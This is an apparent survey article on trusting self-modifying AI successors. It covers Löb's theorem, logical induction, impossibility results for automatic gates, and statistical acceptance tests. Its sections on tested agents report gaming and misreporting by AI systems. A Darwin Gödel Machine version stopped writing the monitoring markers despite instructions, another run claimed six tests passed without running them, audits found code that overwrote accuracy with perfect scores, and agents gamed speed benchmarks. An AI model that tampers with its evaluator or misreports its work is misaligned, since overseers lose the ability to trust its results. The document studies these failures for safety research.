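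A weaker system does not make the successor slower or worse informed. Ordinary arithmetic is enough for most practical reasoning about programs, so a long chain could achieve a great deal before it ended. But each generation can justify fewer further successors than the one before. The agents at the end of the chain are likely to be the most capable, and they either stop improving themselves or continue on some basis other than proof.

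Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless chain in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Weaver considers these clever but nonstandard. Designs of this kind also restrict the goals an agent can have. The forum discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that the basic version of one design requires designers to split a goal into a separate goal for each moment, such as "the reactor doesn't overheat in minute 1". A stronger version can express some, but not all, goals that have no fixed deadline.

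Goals without a deadline are difficult because of the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button. If it fully trusts its successor to ensure this, it doesn't need to press the button itself. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button. An agent with another design, the "consistency waterfall", trusts its own soundness only for goals whose failure a single observation could reveal, such as "the reactor never overheats".

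### Systems that affirm their own soundness in a limited sense

Weaver gives a system a way to endorse all its own theorems without asserting that they are true. He adds the word "assertible", which roughly means "perfectly justified". From A, the system may infer "A is assertible". If both A and "if A, then B" are assertible, so is B. Weaver deliberately leaves out any rule for inferring A from "A is assertible", and he doesn't let the system assume that every statement is either assertible or not.

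If the system has a further axiom that its main axioms are assertible, it can go through any proof line by line and show that the conclusion is assertible too. It can therefore prove that everything it proves is assertible, and it also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the system can't go on to prove that it is consistent.

Weaver closes the gap by adding a rule. If the agent may do something on the basis of a statement, it may also do it on the basis that the statement is assertible. The agent can then act on its assistant's report without checking the proof. The rule also handles the other cases above.

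The drawback is that the agent acts on statements it may be unable to assert, because its designers have told it to. The designers must therefore be right that the axioms of S are true. Weaver proves that if they are, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. If the axioms are merely consistent, it may. For example, when S is ordinary arithmetic with "arithmetic is inconsistent" added, the system proves that "0 = 1" is assertible, and an agent that followed the rule could then justify anything.

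This method works for an assistant that only proves theorems. A successor that acts for itself is a harder case, because the agent has to approve all of the successor's future judgements at once. Weaver suggests forbidding the successor to act, which for a self-modifying AI could mean limiting which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

Weaver also offers a solution for successors that do act, which he admits is nonstandard. The first agent only has to prove that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, that its action will achieve the goal, with "assertible" repeated κ₁ times. The next agent needs κ₂ repetitions, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, and the one after that needs κ₃, where κ₂ = κ₃ + 1. Each agent can approve the next because the next one works to a slightly stricter standard. With ordinary whole numbers, the sequence would eventually reach zero. But any finite number of these equations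 is consistent, so the whole infinite list is too. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number, which makes the agent's proof correspondingly weaker than a proof that the goal will be achieved.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes treating soundness as a question outside the logic. A chess program that doesn't know about castling can reason validly and still be wrong about the game, so no logic can guarantee that its conclusions fit the world. Under this proposal, the agent believes that its logic suits its environment, tests that belief against experience, and trusts any proof in that logic, whoever produced it.

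A reader objected that this only moves the problem. An agent that believes "logic L is sound" can trust other agents that use L, but it now reasons with L plus that belief, and it has no grounds for trusting agents that do the same. The poster replied that the agent only has to trust its successor's proofs in L. That is enough unless the successor approves a successor of its own, because it then relies on the extra belief too.

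### High confidence instead of proof

An agent might settle for being nearly certain. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that an agent can consistently assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities, as long as it knows them only approximately. If it gives a statement a probability strictly between two fractions a and b, it can be certain that the probability lies between them, however close together they are. But it can't always be certain of the exact value. For example, it gives a probability of exactly one half to the statement "I give this statement a probability below one half", but can't tell whether that probability is slightly less than one half. The result shows only that such probabilities exist, and no program could compute them all.

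*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that a program can carry out and that, unlike standard probability theory, allows doubt about logical truths. A program that uses it, called a *logical inductor*, can be about 10% confident that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 until it has computed the digit. It treats its probabilities as prices, so at a probability of 10%, anyone may pay or receive 10 cents for a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficient strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. For example, if the price of a share swung up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so the price has to settle.

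An agent may expect no change in its beliefs on average and still distrust its future self. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent gives a claim a probability of 50%. It expects to become certain later that the claim is true if the claim is false, and certain that the claim is false if the claim is true. Its expected future probability is still 50%, but it thinks its future self will be wrong either way.

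A logical inductor has a stronger form of self-trust. As *Logical Induction* (2016) explains, if it learns that it will later consider a claim more than 95% likely, it will now consider the claim at least 95% likely, even if it previously thought the claim improbable. The exception is when it has information precise enough to do better than its future self. An example is the claim "my future self will give this claim a probability below 0.5". If the inductor learns that the future probability will be exactly 0.5, it concludes that the claim is almost certainly false. If it learns only that the probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the claim a probability of about 0.5.

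It can also gain confidence in its axioms. If they are consistent, it learns to expect no contradiction within a million steps of deduction, or any other number it can compute in advance, but it never becomes certain that no contradiction will ever appear.

These guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have poor bounds on how long that is. Their inductor also uses its resources inefficiently and makes no decisions. The future self that it trusts is the same program after more thought, whereas an agent that rewrites itself has to judge a different program. Even strong confidence in each successor may not be enough for a long chain of them, because small independent risks add up.

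In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) extend the theory to agents that choose by expected utility. They study when a property "tiles", meaning that agents preserve it in the successors they build. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would preserve anything. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for several versions of one decision theory.

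### Whether a capable reasoner needs a special theory

Christiano doubts that the problem needs special attention. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. The agent would estimate whether a proposed successor would do good, just as it estimates anything else. It wouldn't predictably overrate or underrate its successors, and it would be as cautious as the situation requires.

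On this view, an agent doesn't need an axiom that it is trustworthy. People have no such axiom, and trust themselves as far as experience has shown them to be reliable. Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own judgement like that of a wise colleague, as strong but not conclusive evidence. If it learned that it had given a probability of 49% to "I give this claim less than 50%", it would change its mind and believe the claim. He expects researchers either to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI or to be able to leave it to such an AI.

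Christiano also disputes that an agent would need extreme confidence for a billion rewrites. Ten improvements of 30% each would make an AI nearly 14 times as good at designing AI, and it could then replace the earlier work, so only tens of changes may matter. Engineers can introduce small changes in batches, and earlier versions can monitor later ones. He also thinks that the most worrying bugs, which change a program's goal but leave it working almost perfectly, are much easier to avoid than bugs in general.

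Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, would not leave such problems to an AI, because it is risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. People could ask a capable AI for better approximations to ideal probabilistic reasoning because they know what the ideal is. Before anyone understood probability theory, it would have been much harder to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims" and to recognise a good answer. An AI with a reason to deceive its programmers couldn't safely do the work. Soares and Fallenstein accept that early systems could do part of it if people had enough reason to trust the systems' research.

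Current self-modifying systems adopt changes that do better on tests, and Löb's theorem hasn't stopped them, which supports Christiano on one point. The obstacle applies to agents that insist on proof, and Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to rely on proof alone. They studied proof because it was the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

But Christiano starts with an agent that shares our values and judges its successors well, which are the properties people most want to establish. An agent's good record on familiar questions is weak evidence that it can judge a successor more capable than anything it has seen.

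### What cheap proofs change

In 2013, one of the main practical objections to proof was the human labour it took. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved major open conjectures in mathematics and written some of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Finding and writing proofs is therefore much less of a barrier than it was.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes using this progress for programs that inspect and modify themselves. Such programs are hard to analyse in advance because in some languages the meaning of the code can change while it runs. Amin would require every modification to come with a proof. If the proof must show that the change preserves a certain property, people can be confident of that property without knowing which modifications the program will make.

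An agent that works this way doesn't have to trust the source of the proof, which could be a language model that guesses. Weaver's machine had to check its assistant's proof line by line, and a computer can now do this routinely for most proofs of ordinary length.

The Löbian obstacle returns if the agent tries to replace the checker. It may be able to prove that a faster checker accepts nothing that the old one would reject, because this concerns only how two programs behave. But if the new checker uses stronger axioms, the agent can't generally prove from the old axioms that everything the new checker accepts is true.

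People also have to trust the original checker, because a fault in it casts doubt on every proof it accepts. If a bug made the checker accept a proof that 0 = 1, it would also accept a proof that any given modification was safe, and an AI that tried millions of candidate proofs might find the bug. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the core of the checker small and running each proof through a second checker written separately, but if both checkers use the same axioms, they will share any mistake in those axioms.

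Deciding what to prove is harder. A sorting program is correct if its output is in order and contains the same items as its input. Nobody has a comparable definition of "reliable" for a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. An agent could prove that a rewrite leaves all the model's outputs unchanged, which would be useful for making the model faster but not for improving its answers. The agent could also prove that the new model scores higher on a fixed list of questions, but running the test would show the same thing. Designers would like a proof that the model won't mislead people in situations nobody has listed, but they can't yet state that as a theorem.

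A precise theorem may also leave out something important about the world. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. A valid proof based on a model of the circuit without radio waves could still have been wrong about what the device would do. The same could happen to a Gödel machine, because its designers supply the axioms about its hardware and environment.

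## What an automatic check on self-modification can guarantee

Few self-improving systems require a proof before they change. Usually an agent proposes a change to itself, and a test suite, a trained scoring model or an AI reviewer automatically accepts or rejects it. Any procedure that makes this decision is called a gate. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what a gate can guarantee if it must handle every program an agent might propose.

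### Two demands on a gate

Moser and colleagues treat each agent as a program with a true score that measures how good the agent really is. This score may depend on everything the agent would ever do, so there may be no way to calculate it. The gate receives the text of the current agent and of a proposed successor, and must always finish by either accepting or rejecting the successor.

A gate is sound if it accepts only successors with a higher true score than the current agent, and complete if it accepts all such successors. An unsound gate sometimes approves a change that is harmful or brings no improvement (a false acceptance), while an incomplete gate sometimes rejects a real improvement.

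A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. No gate can be both, even for a very simple true score. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it eventually prints 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. The current agent prints 0, so it scores 0. Someone then proposes a program Q that works like this:

1. Q runs the gate on the current agent and Q's own text.
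2. If the gate accepts Q, Q prints 0.
3. If the gate rejects Q, Q prints 1.

If the gate accepts Q, then Q is no better than the current agent, so this is a false acceptance. If the gate rejects Q, then Q scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Q can obtain its own text by Kleene's recursion theorem, and it always completes step 1 because the gate always finishes.

This is a diagonal argument like the one about the halting problem. It works for any true score that depends only on what a program outputs, such as its success rate on a benchmark or its average reward in a simulated environment. One possible behaviour must score higher than another, so that Q can imitate the worse one if the gate accepts Q and the better one if the gate rejects Q.

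The proof depends on the gate always finishing. If the current agent is known to score 0, a gate that was allowed to run forever could run each proposed program and accept it if it ever printed 1. This gate would accept every improvement eventually and would never accept anything else. But if it had run for a week without a result, nobody could tell whether the proposed program was bad or slow.

A gate that has to finish can still avoid all false acceptances by rejecting every proposal it cannot verify. A rejection leaves the agent as it was, so the only loss is the improvements the gate rejects.

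### Searching, randomness, secrecy and memory

An agent doesn't need a verdict on every proposal if it can find one good one. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a search program that reads the code that generates a list of proposals. The program must return an improvement if the list contains one, and otherwise report that it found nothing. They prove that no such program can exist either, using a list that starts with a variant of Q and continues with endless copies of the current agent. The variant runs the search on this list, then prints 0 if the search picks it and 1 if the search does anything else. If the search picks the variant, the variant prints 0 and is no improvement, and neither is a copy. If the search reports that it found nothing, it is wrong, because the variant then prints 1 and is an improvement.

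The same limit applies to a gate that tosses coins, for the same reason as it does to the randomised checker in the problem about doses. If the gate gave the right verdict on every proposal with a probability of at least two thirds, an ordinary program could work out which verdict was more likely and so be a sound and complete gate, which is impossible.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes Q harder to write, but Q exists whether or not anyone writes it, so even a secret gate cannot judge every program correctly. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because an agent that sees verdicts or reviewers' comments can learn to predict the gate.

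A gate with a memory might treat the same program differently at different times, but for each state of its memory, some version of Q defeats the gate in that state. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't help either, because a single program could simulate a proposer, a reviewer and the messages between them.

### How much of this is Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program that always finishes can correctly decide which programs have a given behavioral property, if some programs have it and others lack it. A behavioral property depends on what a program does rather than how its text is written. For a fixed current agent, "scores higher than the current agent" is such a property. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates is therefore close to a restatement of Rice's.

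Others have reached similar conclusions. In their work on introspection, Zhang and colleagues also prove that no program can decide in general whether a modification is an improvement. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) describes how to build a model that defeats any given program for verifying that AI models are aligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether an agent will keep a property when it modifies itself.

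Moser and colleagues give an explicit program that defeats the gate, whereas Rice's theorem shows only that every gate fails somewhere. Their result about searching is also new, because it concerns finding one good program with the help of the code that generates the list, while Rice's theorem concerns sorting all programs correctly. They have also checked their main proofs in Lean. These results don't show that a gate will often be wrong about the proposals it actually receives.

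### What a time limit restores

Guarantees become possible if the score counts only what an agent does within a fixed time. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it prints 1 within a million steps, and 0 otherwise. The gate considers at most 50 proposals and limits the time for generating each one. It can run the current agent and every proposal for up to a million steps each, and return the first proposal that scores higher than the current agent. This search always finishes. If every proposal is generated within its time limit, the search is also sound and complete for the time-limited score.

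Q is no longer a problem because it can't finish within the limit. To determine its output, Q would have to run the gate, which would have to run Q for up to a million steps. Q therefore scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

The limits can be enormous and vary from case to case, as long as the gate can compute them beforehand. The method also works for agents in a simulated environment, if the numbers of moves, actions and observations are finite and all probabilities and rewards are fractions. If the rewards can be any computable numbers, the gate may be unable to determine whether two scores are equal, as with the two treatments that may deliver a dose at the same rate. It can still accept an agent that is better by some minimum margin.

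This result also helps to assess the broader claim in *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) that no program can reliably certify artificial general intelligence, and that an agent therefore can't certify its own. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which is about programs that may run forever, but the agents in the argument have limited time and memory. If the list of tasks is finite, a program could run the agent on all of them. An endless supply of tasks might still make certification impossible, but that would need a separate proof.

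### How approved changes can make an agent worse

A gate that measures the time-limited score without error can still approve one harmful change after another. Moser and colleagues show this with a series of agents that trade slow correct answers for fast ones. Suppose there are four tasks. The true score counts every correct answer, while the measured, time-limited score counts only those that arrive within the limit.

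| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | right but late | right but late | right but late | right but late | 0 | 4 |
| After one change | right in time | right but late | right but late | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| After two changes | right in time | right in time | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |

The gate approves both changes because each raises the measured score by one, but each also lowers the true score by one. With 100 tasks, the same pattern could continue for 50 rounds, until the true score had fallen from 100 to 50. This is drift, a decline over many modifications, each of which the gate accepted. It can happen without a trick like Q and without anyone trying to fool the gate.

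This kind of drift is limited, because an answer that is right within the time limit is also right without one. The true score can therefore never be lower than the measured score. If the agent in the table kept raising its measured score until it reached four out of four, its true score would also be four. The damage lasts only if the measured score stops rising before then. Real tests sometimes give credit for wrong answers, and then this limit doesn't hold. An agent that found a bug in the marking software could raise its measured score to the maximum while its true score fell to zero.

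Moser and colleagues suggest testing the agent with a longer time limit every so often. A long enough test after the first change would show that the agent gets three answers right instead of four. They leave open how quickly an agent could drift if it adapted to the schedule of the longer tests.

### Demanding a proof

A designer who most wants to avoid false acceptances can build a gate, much like the Gödel machine's, that approves a change only if given a valid proof that the change is an improvement. If the axioms are true, every change the gate approves is an improvement.

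However, the gate will miss infinitely many improvements. By going through all possible proofs, a program could list every change from one agent to another that the gate would approve. But no program can list exactly the changes that are improvements, because it would then solve a version of the halting problem. To find out whether an agent ever prints 1, we could run it while waiting for the list to include a change from that agent to a program that simply prints 1. Eventually, either the agent would print 1 or the change would appear on the list.

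So the gate misses infinitely many improvements. If it missed only finitely many, we could add them to the list by hand and make the list complete, which is impossible.

With the simple score used here, the gate misses an improvement only when the *old* agent runs forever without printing 1 and the gate's axioms are too weak to prove that it will. If the old agent is known to print 0, any improvement can be proved simply by recording the new agent's run until it prints 1. With a more ambitious score, such as being right on every possible input, it is also hard to prove things about the new agent.

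The infinitely many improvements that the gate can't approve also may not include most of the ones an agent would want, and the gate can approve infinitely many others. For current AI systems, the difficulty of stating what to prove is a bigger obstacle.

### What human review adds

The theorems apply only to gates that are computer programs. Moser and colleagues point out that the theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, and they recommend basing some decisions on judgements from outside the loop.

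This doesn't show that a person could be a sound and complete gate. A reviewer with an afternoon to read 10,000 lines of code will miss things, and a program that could accurately predict the reviewer's verdict could do the opposite, as Q does.

Even an impossibly good reviewer, one that could always tell whether an ordinary program will stop, would have limits. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) explains that a machine with access to such answers still can't solve the halting problem for machines with the same access. The access raises the limit by exactly one level. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a general form of this result in an argument about overseeing AI. With such a reviewer, the gate would be safe from Q only as long as the agents it judged couldn't consult the same reviewer.

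The theorem also doesn't show that human review is necessary. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, argues that this doesn't follow from the halting problem. An agent needs people only if they are its sole source of some information the task requires.

People are often such a source, because they know what they wanted the agent to do. Someone who used the table's agent for task 4 would notice after the first change that it no longer gave the right answer. The gate wouldn't detect this, because it never waited for the original answer.

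### Agents that gamed their tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code around a language model, checks changes with tests, where the original Gödel machine uses proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, report that in 80 rounds it raised its success rate on a set of software repairs from 20% to 50%. By design, a new version has to run and still be able to edit code, but it doesn't have to score higher than its parent. Versions with higher scores are more likely to be chosen as parents. Two ancestors of the best version scored lower than their own parents, so a check that required improvement at every step would have rejected them.

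In another experiment, the researchers used the system to reduce a kind of hallucination. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and its result without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool call. They scored each version of the agent out of 2, averaged over three tasks. One version legitimately reached 1.67, after its ancestors had tried remedies such as deleting imitated tool calls from the output. Another reached 2 after only two modifications, but it had stopped writing the markers to the log, despite instructions not to change them, so the checker could not detect imitated calls.

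The impossibility theorem doesn't explain this failure. The test had three tasks with time limits, so a sound and complete gate for the measured score exists. A gate that picked the version with the higher score would have correctly identified the cheating version as the higher-scoring one and accepted it. The failure occurred because missing markers counted as a sign of honesty, and the agent could edit the code that wrote the markers. A log the agent couldn't alter would have prevented this particular trick.

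Moser and colleagues call Q the formal counterpart of gaming an evaluator. In both cases, a program does badly at what matters and still gets approval. But Q has to run or predict the gate, while the Darwin Gödel Machine only had to remove some evidence, which it did even though its researchers had hidden the checking code from it. Hiding the code did help, as they saw more gaming when the agent could read it. Q would exist whether or not any agent had ever gamed a test, and agents could still game bad tests if perfect gates were possible.

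There have been other such cases. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to search published records of several self-improving systems for changes that compromised how a system ran, scored, selected or recorded its versions. One example is a pair of lines that replaces the real accuracy with a perfect score before saving it. The model flagged at least one such change in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6% of those of HyperAgents, a related system, but only 18.3% of those of a third system, AFlow.

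These percentages are rough. When Wang and colleagues planted changes to test the auditor, it found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of similar but harmless ones. If a round contained ten harmless changes, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag the round 48% of the time. The planted changes were probably more suspicious than most, so the real rate of false alarms may be lower. The definition of tampering also covers incomplete records as well as inflated scores, regardless of intent.

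The audit also suggests that a score-based gate doesn't remove such changes later. The best final versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine still contained an average of 3.5 flagged changes, and those of HyperAgents contained 5.2. Some of these changes dated from the first ten rounds and were still present dozens of rounds later.

### Keeping the test out of the agent's reach

AIDE², a system that rewrites an AI research agent, had better results with a different arrangement (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). The agent saw one score while it worked on a task, but the system used another score, on data the agent never saw, to decide whether to keep a rewrite. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

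The researchers then tested whether the agents gamed a type of task that had played no part in the selection, which was speeding up pieces of code. They checked whether the gains survived when the code became part of a larger program. The original agent gamed the measurement in 55% of 38 cases and the final one in 32%, about nine fewer cases. The final agent also contained a repair to a faulty scoring script, which had failed every test case whenever one crashed. This is encouraging, though an agent that can repair a scoring script may also be able to corrupt one.

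Even with separate data, the gate can err because scores vary by chance. It may accept a rewrite that was merely lucky, and every later rewrite then builds on it. One rule in the final version of AIDE² was meant to avoid choosing solutions with lucky scores, but when the researchers replayed it on later runs, it had never changed a choice. Lu describes an experiment in which a program accepted edits that raised its score on a sample but left its true performance unchanged.

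A hidden test can also have the same blind spot in every round. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that a fixed bias may repeatedly favour unsafe changes, but that changing the test alters the standard later versions have to meet. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators improve along with the agents, but promotes a new evaluator only after checking it against correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator. Designers can also score the same agents with both the old and new tests. If the new test gives them all higher marks, a rise in scores after the switch doesn't mean the agents have improved.

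## Keeping the total risk of harmful updates within a limit

A gate that relies on test scores will sometimes approve a bad change that scored well by luck. Designers can therefore set an error budget in advance, which limits the total risk of such approvals across all the agent's updates. Each proposed update uses up part of the budget, because the gate has some small chance of accepting that update if it is bad.

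If the gate has a 1% chance of accepting a harmful update each time, the sum of these chances grows without limit. If the chance for update number n is instead 1% divided by n², the chances are 1%, 0.25%, 0.11% and so on, and their sum never exceeds about 1.6%, however many updates there are. The probability that the gate ever accepts a harmful update can't exceed this sum, even if its mistakes are not independent.

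In return, the gate has to become much stricter. By update 100, a bad change must have at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing. Good changes have to pass the same test, so the agent might almost stop improving.

### How a strict gate blocks improvements

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) asks whether a gate can keep the total risk finite and still accept an unlimited number of improvements. The gate in this analysis is a classifier that accepts or rejects each proposed change based on features it measures. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts change n if the change is unsafe, and sₙ the chance that the gate accepts it if the change is safe. To meet both goals, the sum of all the δₙ must be finite and the sum of all the sₙ must be infinite.

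These demands conflict when safe and unsafe changes can look alike. Suppose each change gets a safety score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width, with the safe curve centred one standard deviation higher. To accept only 1% of unsafe changes, the gate needs a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average unsafe change. That is 1.33 above the average safe change, so only about 9% of safe changes pass. To accept only one unsafe change in a million, the gate needs a threshold so high that only 87 in a million safe changes pass.

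Scrivens derives a limit on s for any given δ. For a separation of 1, one form of it is

s ≤ 2.72 × δ^(2/3).

If δₙ is 0.01/n², then sₙ is at most 0.126/n^(4/3), which sums to about 0.45 over all n. So even if every proposed change were safe, the gate would accept fewer than 0.5 changes in total on average, however long it ran. The total is also finite for any schedule in which δₙ falls as a power of n and has a finite sum, as long as no measurement is overwhelmingly more common among safe changes than among unsafe ones.

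Some schedules fall more slowly and still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n). With one of these, a classifier may be able to satisfy both demands, but the improvements come very slowly. For a fixed number of updates N and a total risk B, the best policy is to divide the risk equally. The expected number of accepted changes is then at most

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + separation),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations from its centre.

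For a million updates, a total risk of 1 and a separation of 1, the formula gives about 87 accepted changes. A total risk of 1 is a loose limit, since the gate would accept one change on average if all million were unsafe. With a total risk of 1%, the formula gives only about two accepted changes.

| Number of updates | Most a classifier can accept on average (total risk 1, separation 1) | Accepted by a verifier that passes half of all safe changes |
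|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 500,000 |

### What the verifier assumes

The verifier in the last column accepts a change only if it can prove the change is safe. Scrivens's main example starts with a controller that, in a list of situations, is known to keep a robot at least a distance m from any obstacle. Suppose changing the controller's settings by an amount d never shifts the robot's path by more than L × d. Any change smaller than m/L then shifts the path by less than m, so the robot can't hit anything in those situations. The verifier accepts all such changes and rejects the rest.

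This is also a yes-or-no rule based on a measurement, but it avoids the limit on classifiers. The region it accepts contains no unsafe changes, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap there.

The proof is only as reliable as the list of situations and the value of L. For the language model GPT-2, Scrivens counted a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions, with a fivefold safety factor. All 50 changes tested inside the accepted region were safe. The verifier would have rejected all 100 changes tested outside it, although 92 of them were also safe.

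The figure of 500,000 assumes that half of all safe changes pass. About 35% did in the GPT-2 experiment, and 29% did in an experiment with a small controller. A safe change also isn't necessarily an improvement, and every accepted version has to stay close to the original. When Scrivens used a mathematically derived value of L instead of an estimate, a model the size of Qwen-7B could take only about two training steps before it left the accepted region. To go further, someone would have to verify a new starting point.

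### Whether longer testing helps

The ceiling on classifiers doesn't apply if the measurements separate safe and unsafe changes perfectly, or if designers allow only changes from a set they have already verified. It may not apply if the number of possible changes is finite, because a classifier might learn to sort them all correctly. It also matters less over short runs, since accepting nine of 100 safe changes may be enough.

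The ceiling holds for a fixed separation between the curves, but longer testing can increase that separation. Suppose the safety score is an average over independent test tasks. Using 25 times as many tasks reduces the score's standard deviation to one fifth, so curves that were one standard deviation apart are now five apart. At a false acceptance rate of one in a million, the gate would then accept about 60% of safe changes instead of 0.009%.

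The tests don't have to grow very fast. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, consider a simple test of whether a new version of an agent has a higher average score than the old one, where scores range from 0 to 1. If the true difference is μ, the permitted chance of false acceptance is α and the permitted chance of missing the improvement is β, it is enough to use more than

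(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

test tasks. For an improvement of 10 percentage points and a 10% chance of missing it, this is about 2,700 tasks when α is 1% and about 5,500 when α is one in a million. If the gate divides 1% by n², update 100 therefore needs only about twice as many tasks as update 1, and update 1,000,000 about four times as many.

So a gate that tests later candidates for longer can keep the total risk finite while still accepting improvements of this size. This works only where the test results of safe and unsafe changes overlap because of chance. An update that made an agent leak passwords would look as harmless after 5,000 arithmetic problems as after 50.

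### Betting on an update

Many self-improving agents use a much simpler rule and keep a change whenever the score goes up. An agent that does this hundreds of times with the same small test set will keep many changes that scored well by luck. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares it to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one set of data and keeps whatever looks significant.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes one such result. A coding agent changed its instructions to stop working once a program seemed to pass the first example. On 40 test problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the simple rule accepted the change, but the change lowered the agent's score on a separate set of problems.

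PACE, the gate that ZayxShawn proposes, runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignores ties. If the new version is no better, it should win at most half of the remaining comparisons. The gate starts with one imaginary dollar and bets half of its current money on the new version in each of these comparisons. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.

If the new version is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in 20. The gate accepts the change if the money reaches 20 dollars, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is also one loss. Four wins and two losses would leave 1.27 dollars. The gate can check the money after every task and stop early, because the one-in-20 limit holds whenever it stops.

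ZayxShawn tried this with small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts. When no real improvement was available, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and at least 72% of them did not improve performance on fresh problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run.

When the starting prompt contained a very harmful instruction, PACE accepted its removal and no other change. When removing a milder instruction was worth 18 points, the simple rule gained all 18 on average, while PACE gained only 14 because smaller improvements take longer to confirm.

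PACE limits the risk for each candidate, not for the whole run. With a 5% limit per candidate, it could accept up to 50 of 1,000 useless changes on average.

### Limiting the chance of any mistake

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine limits the risk for the whole run. It replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's design with a statistical test, which can be a betting test like the one in PACE. Each test has its own permitted chance of false acceptance, and these chances add up to no more than a limit chosen in advance. For example, the permitted chance for test number k can be the total limit divided by k(k + 1). If the limit is 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance and the tenth about 0.045%. In a betting test that starts with 1 dollar, the money must then reach 40 dollars in the first test and 2,200 dollars in the tenth for the update to be accepted.

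The probability is then at least 95% that every change the machine ever accepts raises its true score. This doesn't guarantee that the machine will accept any changes.

The guarantee also requires the agent to choose a candidate before it sees the test results, and to test it on newly drawn tasks. A failed test still uses up its part of the budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The agent must be unable to alter the test, the test data or the record of the budget, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that rewrites its own gate.

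Wu and colleagues credit Feng and colleagues with studying similar rules in 2021 for updates to medical prediction models. Feng's group had already found that such a gate becomes less able to approve good updates as it uses up its budget.

The problem can be severe even at the start. Gao and colleagues tested two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine in 30 runs each, with 30 rounds per run. One version accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all 30 runs. The permitted risk was a generous 50% per run, but each test used only 40 tasks. Under Wu and colleagues' formula for the second version's test, a candidate had to beat the current agent by about 32 percentage points in the first round and 52 in the last.

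### Limiting the share of harmful updates

An agent may be able to tolerate a few harmful updates if most are good. TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, therefore limits the expected share of harmful updates among those it accepts. In their main experiments, an update counted as harmful if it lowered the agent's true score by at least 10 percentage points, and the limit was 30%.

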